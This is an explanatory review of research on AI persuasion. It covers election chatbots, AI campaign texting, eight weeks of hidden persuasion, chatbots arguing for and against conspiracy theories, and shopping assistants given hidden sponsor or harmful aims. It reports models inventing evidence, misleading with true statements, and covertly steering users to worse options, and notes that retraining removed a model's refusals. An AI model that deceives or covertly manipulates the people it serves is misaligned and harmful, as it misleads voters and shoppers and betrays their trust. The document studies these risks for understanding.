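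The bots' claims were mostly accurate, but bots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Rand thinks the models reproduce a difference in accuracy between left-leaning and right-leaning material online. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) also warns that arguments made of accurate claims can mislead by what they omit.

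### Chatbots compared with campaign advertisements

Campaigns already spend heavily on persuasion, so a chatbot adds to their power only if it works better, costs less or reaches different people. Lin and colleagues compared their chatbot results with the effects of advertisements in earlier studies, which had different participants and settings. Chen, Kalla and Le tested chatbots and advertisements in the same experiment, with 12,988 participants, in August 2025.

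On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and a human video raised it by 13.5. The comparison on the minimum wage is less reliable, because a technical fault replaced the human advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead used data from their earlier study, in which the advertisement raised support by 9.7 points, and reweighted those participants to resemble the new ones. This reduced the advertisement's estimated effect to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The correction is large for two samples that differed only slightly on average, and without it the chatbots' lead would be about half as big.

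All four models beat the immigration video. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on both issues (22.4 points on immigration and 15.9 on the minimum wage), while Grok 4 was weakest on immigration at 18.8. None of the models refused to persuade. A second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 participants, used newer models and had each bot argue against the participant's position. Claude again did best, and Grok did worst.

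Earlier in 2025, Chen and colleagues had found no advantage for chatbots over advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The models have since improved, but they also write more. The median chatbot wrote 281 words per conversation in the earlier study and 614 in August 2025, while the advertisements stayed the same length. The change in results fits the British finding that AI persuades through the amount it writes.

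Another result fits less well. Chen, Kalla and Le copied the British prompt that told models to supply facts, and it made no overall difference. Its effect was 19.6 points on immigration, compared with 21.0 for a plain instruction to persuade, and 13.9 on the minimum wage, compared with 13.3. The prompt slightly helped Claude, Gemini and Grok but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, so the best prompt for one model can be a poor one for another. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts without being told to, which would explain a small gain but not GPT-4.1's loss.

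### What it costs to persuade a voter

The estimate by Chen and colleagues of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for a chatbot, compared with about $100 for an advertisement, depends on several assumptions, above all on how many people agree to talk. (Simon gives the published range as $48 to $75.)

The advertisement's cost per voter won is the price of showing it once divided by the chance that one showing wins a voter. Practitioners put the price at $50 per thousand views in the 2024 campaign, or 5 cents per view. The researchers assumed a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points, or 0.0005 voters per view, which gives $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100 per voter. At Google's prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, the same calculation gives $5 to $16. The $100 estimate combines the highest price with the lowest effect that any of the consulted experts suggested.

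For a chatbot, the cost per persuaded voter is

*cost* = (*a* / *r* + *p* + *m*) / *e*

where *a* is the cost of showing one person the invitation, *r* is the share who start talking, *p* is any payment to them, *m* is the cost of running the model, and *e* is the lasting effect of a conversation.

In the test that offered people a dollar to chat, the researchers spent $96.35 on Meta advertisements that reached 8,253 people, so the cost per person reached, *a*, was 1.17 cents. Of these, 102 wrote at least one statement to the bot, so the response rate, *r*, was 1.24% and advertising cost 94 cents per conversation. Gift cards added $1.65 per conversation and the model about 5 cents, for a total of $2.64. With an effect of five percentage points, the cost per persuaded voter was 2.64 / 0.05 = $53.

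The other two estimates came from different ways of recruiting people. Advertising without paying participants cost $199.74 for 55 conversations, or $74 per persuaded voter. The survey platform Prolific supplied conversations at $2.39 each, or $48 per persuaded voter, but it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes.

Changing only the share who talk, and keeping the other figures from the paid test, gives the following costs:

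| Share who start talking | Cost of finding one person | Total per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $11.67 | $13.37 | $267 |
| 0.35% | $3.34 | $5.03 | $101 |
| 1.24% (observed) | $0.94 | $2.64 | $53 |
| 5% | $0.23 | $1.93 | $39 |

The chatbot is cheaper than the $100 advertisement only if at least about one person in 280 agrees to talk. Once more than a few per cent agree, further replies hardly lower the price, because most of it is the payment to participants, but they still increase the number of voters a campaign can win. To match the roughly $7 that an advertisement costs under the median expert's estimate, the operator would have to stop paying people and still get nearly 4% of them to talk.

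The observed share is itself a high estimate. The invitations came from a university, and people tend to answer universities more readily than other senders. Also, only 73 of the 102 people wrote a second statement, whereas the median participant in the survey experiments took four turns. Counting just those 73 conversations raises the cost from $53 to $73. Chen and colleagues found that Prolific users engaged more with the bot than people who came from Meta, so the five-point effect may be too high for the people a campaign would reach. Halving the effect would double the cost.

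### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns can text voters without waiting for them to click on an advertisement. In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used LLMs to continue the conversation when voters replied. Ace Parsi, a Democrat whose campaign for Congress in West Virginia did this, told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel listened to. Experts in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) said that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats, though nobody knew how many campaigns used it for texting.

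A person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when a voter replies. The campaign gives the model approved material and tells it how to engage voters. For example, the texting company Convos has its bots say one sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. Another company, Akillion, offers a bot that discusses subjects such as police reform and taxes. The bots also record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use this information to plan later messages. Some bots try to change voters' minds, but much of what the companies sell is closer to an opinion survey.

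Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 by July 2026, half of its target for the year. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which also runs AI texting, told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a rate of about 1%. Both statements could be true if the firm texts the same voters several times or counts the bot's replies among the texts. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports a 1.7% response rate for one campaign. The 5% to 10% estimate comes from someone who sells the service, and the lower rates are close to the 1.24% who answered the bot in the paid Meta test.

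A reply does not show that anyone's vote changed. To measure that, a campaign could text a random half of its list and compare turnout and opinions in the two halves. Without random assignment, the results are hard to interpret. After the 2018 elections, the volunteer group Tech for Campaigns found that voters who had received texts were 1% more likely to vote, as BuzzFeed News' *All Those Texts You Receive From Political Campaigns Actually Work* reports. The article notes that this is a correlation. Campaigns may have texted people who were already more likely to vote.

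In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that called itself human was no more persuasive than one that called itself an AI (a difference of 0.00 on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033). This may reassure campaigns that worry voters will stop listening once they know they are texting with an AI. One vendor told Campaigns & Elections, in *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, that some people reply more readily when they know, though he called this evidence anecdotal. Campaigns may still damage their reputations, since voters can change their minds and yet resent how it happened. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), who studied this in the United States and Britain, describe two penalties, one for trying to persuade people and one for using AI.

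Identity disclosure therefore seems to give voters little protection against persuasion itself. Warnings about AI persuasion may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested whether a general warning protected people from bots told to use either facts or emotions, and added a more specific warning in a second experiment. The intervention helped. But a campaign trying to win votes has little reason to include such a warning, so it would have to come from someone else.

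### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Whoever controls a chatbot that people already use for work or homework could slip political arguments into ordinary conversations without first having to get their attention. This method is known as stealth persuasion. Kalla (2026) tested it in a preregistered field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Joshua Kalla, a Yale political scientist, also worked on both comparisons with advertisements.

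He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three arms for eight weeks:

- **Stealth persuasion:** a custom-built chatbot that argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that aim.
- **Ordinary chatbot:** the same service without the hidden instructions, as a control.
- **Ordinary chatbot, then open persuasion:** the unmodified chatbot followed by one overtly persuasive conversation.

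Stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the 0.36 produced by the single overt conversation. In a yes-or-no version of the policy question, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 28 points, as in the invented town described earlier, they would be about 1 point and 10 points.

The stealth effect may be zero. If the three arms were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and an unadjusted comparison of two arms would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's initial views would narrow that margin, but probably not enough to distinguish the estimated effect of 0.034 from zero. Without that adjustment, the top of the range would be about 0.12, still only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

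In the overt arm, a single conversation moved similar people a long way on the same policy. This makes the hidden chatbot's small effect much more informative, because it rules out the possibilities that Kalla's participants were unusually stubborn or that nobody changes their mind about this policy.

The difference between the arms still has several possible causes, including dose. Most people do not often ask a chatbot about economic policy, and the hidden instructions applied only when the topic arose. If it arose for one participant in ten, and the hidden argument worked on those people almost as well as an open one, the average effect over the whole arm would be about a tenth of 0.36, almost exactly what Kalla found.

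The average of 0.034 could also arise if everyone encountered the argument many times but barely noticed it, because it appeared as a remark in an answer to some other question. If the dose was too small, an operator could get a much larger effect by making the chatbot raise the topic itself. If the arguments were too indirect, the chatbot would also have to argue more openly, and users would then be more likely to notice.

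The stealth and overt arms differed in both dose and indirectness, so comparing their average effects cannot separate the two. Counting how often the policy came up in each person's chats would help, but people who talk about economic policy are probably more interested in it than other people, and perhaps harder or easier to persuade. A cleaner test would add an arm in which the chatbot brings up the policy at set intervals while still hiding its aim. Another could give everyone one hidden argument and compare its effect with that of one open argument of the same length.

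Timing may also exaggerate the difference. The overt conversation came after the eight weeks with the chatbot, while some of the hidden arguments may have been weeks old when Kalla measured people's views. But if the 21 points faded as fast as the chatbot's effect in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, about 8 would remain after a month, still far more than 1.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. His experiment supports this for an assistant that discusses politics only when the subject comes up. It is less reassuring about an assistant that steers conversations towards politics, or one with a very large audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025, and one per cent of them is 1.2 million people. This calculation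 illustrates how much reach could matter, but it is not a forecast, because it relies on an uncertain estimate and a survey answer may not be a settled opinion.

### The dispute over reach

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as it is in experiments, the 2026 midterms should have shown it. Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026). More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, who lost heavily. Tadepalli adds that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful AI persuasion should have helped Republicans do better than the polls predicted. He also points to the low response to AI texts and the small audiences of covert foreign campaigns.

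*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) offers a general reason to expect this. Most people follow little political news, and AI is more likely to reinforce such habits than to change them. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of real-world influence than to the experiments. His best guess is that AI is more persuasive overall than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional. But he notes that experiments can also understate what AI can do, since practical and ethical limits stop researchers from using a model's full capabilities.

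The advertisements are weak evidence about chatbots. Most of the experiments that found large effects tested conversations, while the advertisements were videos, and many of them were absurd. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one that showed Democratic politicians plotting inside a Trojan horse, and quotes a voter who remembered only that what he had seen was clearly fake. If the advertisements failed, that reflects what campaigns chose to make more than how well a model argues. A lost election doesn't prove that they failed, because the party might have lost by more without them.

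Another reply is that the most effective persuasion may be the hardest to see. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms may be discovered much later and that people who were targeted have reasons to keep quiet. This is true, but it is not evidence that such persuasion happened. Kalla's experiment also weakens the argument in the case of one kind of covert influence, since he knew exactly who had received the hidden treatment and still found almost no effect.

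It may also still be early. AI texting companies were still looking for customers in the summer of 2026, and Republican strategists told NHPR that campaigns were still learning to use the technology. One of them expects AI advertisements to be indistinguishable from ordinary ones by 2028. But better production would not make people more willing to start a conversation, which is where the chatbots have had the most difficulty.

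Small effects can still decide close elections. Trump won Michigan by 0.3% in 2016, according to BuzzFeed News. In a hypothetical state with five million voters, that margin would be 15,000 votes. Suppose one campaign texts every voter there, and those who reply react like the Americans in the *Nature* study, with one in 25 changing how they intend to vote and a third of those changes lasting until election day.

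At a response rate of 1.7%, 85,000 people would talk to the bot and about 1,130 would switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would move by about 2,270 votes. At a 10% response rate, the top of Santalucia's range, it would move by about 13,300, nearly enough to change the winner. The real shift would probably be smaller, because these figures assume that every switch favours the campaign, that the other side does not respond, and that strangers who answer a text are as easy to persuade as paid volunteers.

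The polls that Tadepalli cites could not detect effects this small. A change of 2,270 votes is less than 0.05% of the hypothetical electorate, and 13,300 is less than 0.3%, while the polls were off by about four percentage points for other reasons. The midterm results are therefore evidence against AI persuasion large enough to swing an ordinary election, but they don't rule out an effect that would matter in a race as close as Michigan's in 2016.

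## Chatbots that argue for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories, which blame events on secret plots by powerful people, let researchers test whether chatbots move people more easily towards the truth than away from it, because the evidence usually favours one side. If people can recognise good evidence in a conversation, it should be easier to talk them out of a false theory than into one. Election experiments measure how far chatbots move people but don't test this, because voters can reasonably disagree about candidates and policies.

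### The 2024 debunking study

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested only a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo received the rating, the participant's reasons and an instruction to argue against the theory. So someone who cited the way a particular building fell on 9/11 would get an answer about that building rather than a general defence of the official account.

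The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that chatted about subjects such as cats and dogs. In a second experiment, the difference from the control group was 12.3 points. The political effects in the British experiments faded, but this reduction in belief was about the same size two months later. Costello and colleagues take this as a sign that people had thought the arguments through.

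The journal *Science* attached a warning to the study in 2026. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the analysis used different screening rules from those the article described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 the researchers posted corrected files in the study's archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20% and stays down for two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. Those experiments are more reassuring than a reanalysis because they don't depend on the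 original data.

The 2024 study gave one hint that a chatbot's ability to persuade depends on the truth. About two dozen participants (1.2%) named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments, and the chatbot did not reliably reduce their belief in it. But the group was small, and the model may have tended not to argue against established facts. At that point, nobody had yet told a chatbot to promote conspiracy theories.

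### The same theories argued both ways

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that argue for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued against the theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). It was important to use the same kind of people for both tasks because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many ways besides this one belief.

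The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained so that it rarely refused. The second used ordinary GPT-4o, and the fourth used four newer models with their normal safeguards. In all three, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief after bunking (points) | Change in belief after debunking (points) |
|---|---|---|
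| GPT-4o, refusals removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The fourth of the newer models, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. For the two versions of GPT-4o, the difference between bunking and debunking could have been due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the retrained version, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. In the first experiment, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99.

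These figures compare belief before and after the conversations, since no group had a neutral conversation. Any drift in opinion unrelated to the chatbots would therefore enlarge one measured effect and shrink the other. If belief would have fallen by one point anyway, for example, the true effects in the first experiment would be 14.7 points for bunking and 11.1 for debunking. The gap between the two groups would still be 25.8 points, so the chatbots clearly changed people's minds, but it is less certain that they did so equally well in both directions.

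Not every theory was clearly false. Some participants named the possible laboratory origin of COVID-19, and a chatbot arguing for that theory may be right. Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories to represent poorly supported claims, which is reasonable on average but makes the comparison between true and false claims less clear. The results were not very different for theories with a clearer answer. Among 43 people who discussed whether 9/11 was an inside job, the chatbot raised belief by 19 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 26 when it argued against it, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

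Participants in the first experiment liked the bunking chatbot better:

- They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot.
- They gave it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, compared with 5.14.
- They found it more collaborative, but no more or less biased.
- Their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37.

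The second experiment showed the same pattern. One likely reason is that people had picked theories they half believed, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them while the bunking chatbot agreed with them. However, in an analysis that pools all four experiments, the debunking chatbot got slightly better ratings. Costello and colleagues do not explain the conflict. In either case, people's ratings of a chatbot did not indicate that it was misleading them.

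People also have trouble spotting a wrong adviser on questions with known answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer puzzles about physics, probability and logic, then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for a right or wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a reliable model 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable model 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

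In the same experiments, arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their answer. The researchers had chosen puzzles that most people find hard. Students in a pilot got 47% right, about the same as guessing. Most participants therefore knew too little to check what the AI told them. People who are unsure about a conspiracy theory often know too little to check claims about it, too.

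AI may be better than people at persuading others of falsehoods. In a follow-up experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, the model DeepSeek v3 outperformed paid humans at steering quiz-takers towards wrong answers, but not towards right ones.

### Where debunking did better

Two groups can have the same average change even when the individuals in them changed in different ways. In the first of the 2026 experiments, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% in the bunking group. Bunking more often produced small shifts, persuading many people that their theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs almost completely.

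This could be because a single fact can disprove a theory, while suggestive evidence rarely proves one. The scale may also contribute, because participants started at 55 on average, so more of them had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40. The same pattern appeared with the newer models.

Later correction also worked. After the final ratings, the researchers told everyone in the bunking group that the AI had probably misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. This is encouraging, but the conditions were ideal. The second chatbot had the full transcript and the first one's secret instructions, and it replied within minutes. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never receive a correction.

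The correction does not fully test whether truth has an advantage either. In the fourth experiment, the debunking group also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed low. A bunking chatbot might have undone the debunking just as well, but nobody tested this. Because everyone in the bunking group received a correction, the experiments cannot show whether their new beliefs would have lasted two months, as the effects of debunking did in 2024.

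The largest difference was in what people said they would tell others. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. Five AI models judged whether each post supported the theory. After debunking, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one against it rose by 22.2. After bunking, the share willing to publish a supporting post rose by only about 9 points with Claude and Grok and 4 with Gemini, and all of these increases could be due to chance.

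In conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguing against a conspiracy theory (debunking) changed sharing about three times as much as arguing for one (bunking). The ratio across all conversations is 28 to 1, mainly because GPT-5.2 resisted instructions to bunk. Belief moved about equally in both groups, so it does not explain the difference. Debunking changed sharing more even among people whose belief had not moved in the direction the AI argued. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about posting something that might be false because it could damage their reputation.

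If so, a chatbot that persuades people to believe a conspiracy theory may add less to public argument than its effect on their beliefs suggests. However, the posts were imaginary, and people who say they would keep quiet online may still act on a new belief in private, for example by refusing a vaccine.

### Truthfulness instructions and refusals

The third experiment repeated the second, but the instructions now required the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments instead of allowing it to invent evidence. Debunking worked as well as before, but bunking became much weaker, for two reasons.

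First, the model did not argue for the theory in 14.8% of bunking conversations. Costello and colleagues found that it often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Second, when the model did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than ordinary GPT-4o. Its effect was about 8 points, or 64% as large.

Together these figures imply an average rise of 4 or 5 points across all bunking conversations, compared with about 12 without the instruction. Costello and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the model changing sides, but by this rough calculation weaker arguments account for about half of it.

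The instruction works because these chatbots persuade by supplying evidence, and poorly supported theories have fewer accurate facts behind them. It doesn't weaken debunking, which already relies on facts. *Just the Facts* tested eight versions of the debunking conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect held in most of them. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasion seen in the British research did not appear here when the chatbot argued for the better-supported side.

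The evidence for the rule is still limited because the researchers compared separate experiments instead of randomly assigning people to a chatbot with or without the rule, and participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. The steady debunking effect suggests that this did not matter much.

GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had such a rule, although its instructions allowed it to make things up. When told to promote a theory, it did so in 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and openly refused in 15.6%. Belief among the people it was supposed to convince fell by 14 points. Of the claims it made for the assigned side, 3.6% were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini.

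GPT-4o complied readily, but OpenAI's newer model strongly resisted arguing for conspiracy theories, so a developer can build in this resistance without making a model less capable overall. Powerful models do not become resistant automatically, since the other three complied in 88% to 97% of conversations. Inventing more evidence did not clearly make those three more persuasive. Gemini made the largest share of false claims among them but had the smallest bunking effect.

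### What a truthfulness rule cannot stop

Bunking under the rule still raised belief because a model can mislead with true statements, which is called paltering. For example, a chatbot could accurately describe secret government experiments from the 1950s and let the listener conclude that the government is spraying people from aircraft today. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find few errors. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 11.5 points with ordinary GPT-4o and by 5.1 points under the rule.

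Models can slant facts even without an instruction to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model wrote one neutral summary and another for an institution with a goal, such as increasing sales. The institutional summaries tended to put the favourable facts first and word the unfavourable ones more gently, for example by describing a cost as "just $8,900", but they rarely left facts out. The study measured the texts and not their effect on readers, so it remains unclear how much this slanting changes decisions.

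Ordinary training may make paltering more frequent and more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) links both effects to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. A rule against paltering would have to cover the overall impression an answer leaves, which is much harder to check than a single claim.

A truthful chatbot, unlike one that is free to invent evidence, also needs facts to work with. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot debunking within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points compared with a control group, roughly half the effect in the 2024 study. The chatbot still reduced belief more than a static list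 of the known facts did. In the Trump case, where almost nothing was public about the gunman's motives, it relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait for it.

The rule's most basic limit is that an operator who wants to mislead people can leave it out, since in the third experiment it was part of the instructions that an operator writes. Resistance that the developer has trained into the model, as in GPT-5.2, is harder to remove, but FAR.AI's version of GPT-4o shows that further training can remove refusals. An operator could also choose another model, since three of the four newer models promoted the theories when asked.

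## Assistants that tilt purchases and everyday answers

The company that runs a shopping assistant can use standing instructions, which shoppers cannot see, to give it an aim other than finding what they would like. Someone who asks it for a good thriller usually assumes it is looking for a book they will enjoy. Researchers who study shopping can also record what people choose, which is a firmer outcome than a score on a rating scale.

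### A bookshop with a hidden sales target

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one of 5,495 Kindle books to receive after the study. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, and people choosing freely would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

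Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which searched the catalogue for them. One version of the chat put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In another, the model was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A second experiment a few weeks later added a version with an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels, and one in which the model was told to hide what it was doing.

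| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

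Chatting instead of searching made little difference by itself to how often people chose sponsored books. Telling the model to persuade raised the share who chose one by 34.4 percentage points over the neutral chat, so it moved nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. The five models did not differ reliably. Only 22.3% of people in the persuasion version noticed any bias, but most of the books they named were sponsored.

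Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with labels, but the difference could be due to chance. The published standard errors are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one, so labels may help somewhat. The two groups were also recruited in different weeks. The low detection score in the labelled version is hard to interpret, because people who saw an open "Sponsored" label might not have called it bias. More than half of participants still chose a sponsored book after a clear warning, so labels leave most of the influence in place.

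The models did much of their promotion by presenting unsponsored books less favorably. They added caveats to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and described unsponsored books flatly 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The models rarely made things up. Conversations with more of this uneven treatment were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics.

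Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the versions, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that the models had created real conviction. But most people may not have cared much which book they had. About two-thirds took the dollar, although books in the catalogue had an average price of $7.40, and it is easy to change a choice that matters so little to people. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. Both points suggest that the effect would be smaller for a car or a pension, although a real advertiser could also promote products that suit the shopper, which might make the effect larger.

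The effect is far larger than in the eight-week test of stealth political persuasion, where it was close to zero. Purchases are probably easier to influence because shoppers have asked for a recommendation and often have no settled preference, whereas many people have held their political views for years.

### When the recommended option is worse

Steering did the book readers little harm, since the sponsored books were as good as the others. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested an assistant that steered people towards options that would harm them. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations. One group considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the other considered personal problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For the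 purchases, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription.

Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. There were three versions of the assistant:

- The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user's interests.
- The second assistant had a hidden aim. It earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one.
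- The third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Purchases: moved to the best option | Personal problems: moved to a harmful option | Personal problems: moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

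The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (62.3% with a hidden aim and 35.8% with the neutral assistant), but the standardised effect the researchers report matches the figures in the table.

Giving the assistant a list of tactics did not make it more effective, so a company could build one like this without any knowledge of psychology. In the purchase scenarios, the tactics may have made people more suspicious. In their comments afterwards, 28.9% of people who used the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim and none of those who used the neutral assistant. Most people in all three groups still described their assistant as helpful.

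These percentages are rough. The study split 233 people into six groups of about 39 and had them choose unbranded products for an imaginary person without spending any money. Even with the neutral assistant, more than a quarter of purchase decisions got worse. Still, the gap between the neutral and manipulative assistants is too large to be due to chance.

A much milder instruction can also lead a model to recommend a worse deal. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a travel assistant is told that its website has sponsorship deals with three airlines and must help a user choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and a comparable one for $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. In another test, the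 models were told to promote payday lenders, and the user described money troubles. The open models promoted a lender in 95.8% of their replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs.

In the flight test, when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate at which the open models recommended the expensive flight fell to 1.0%, and the rate for the OpenAI models fell to zero. A table probably works because it gives the same facts about each option, which prevents the uneven descriptions the models used in the bookshop. But this test had no human shoppers, and the defence helps only people who think to ask for a table. An operator could also instruct the model to slant its tables.

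### Advertising in chatbots and the promise of separate answers

Companies that sell chatbot advertising say they do not let sponsors tilt answers in this way. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to logged-in adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. By October, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

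The advertisements appear below the answer. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system matches them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their reactions to earlier advertisements. Someone looking for recipes might see one for a meal kit. Advertisers bid in an auction whose outcome also depends on relevance, and pay per view or per click. They receive total views and clicks but cannot read the conversations. At launch, OpenAI kept advertisements away from topics such as health and politics.

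OpenAI promises that advertisements are always labelled, stay separate from the answer and do not influence it. Other companies had different policies in May 2026, according to Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*:

- Microsoft put advertisements below Copilot's answer, with a sentence linking them to the conversation.
- Google put them above, below and in some countries inside the AI summaries in its search results.
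- Meta said it may use conversations with its AI to choose advertisements on its other platforms.
- Perplexity ranked products by algorithm and did not let advertisers pay for a place among related products.
- Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements and of paid influence on its answers.

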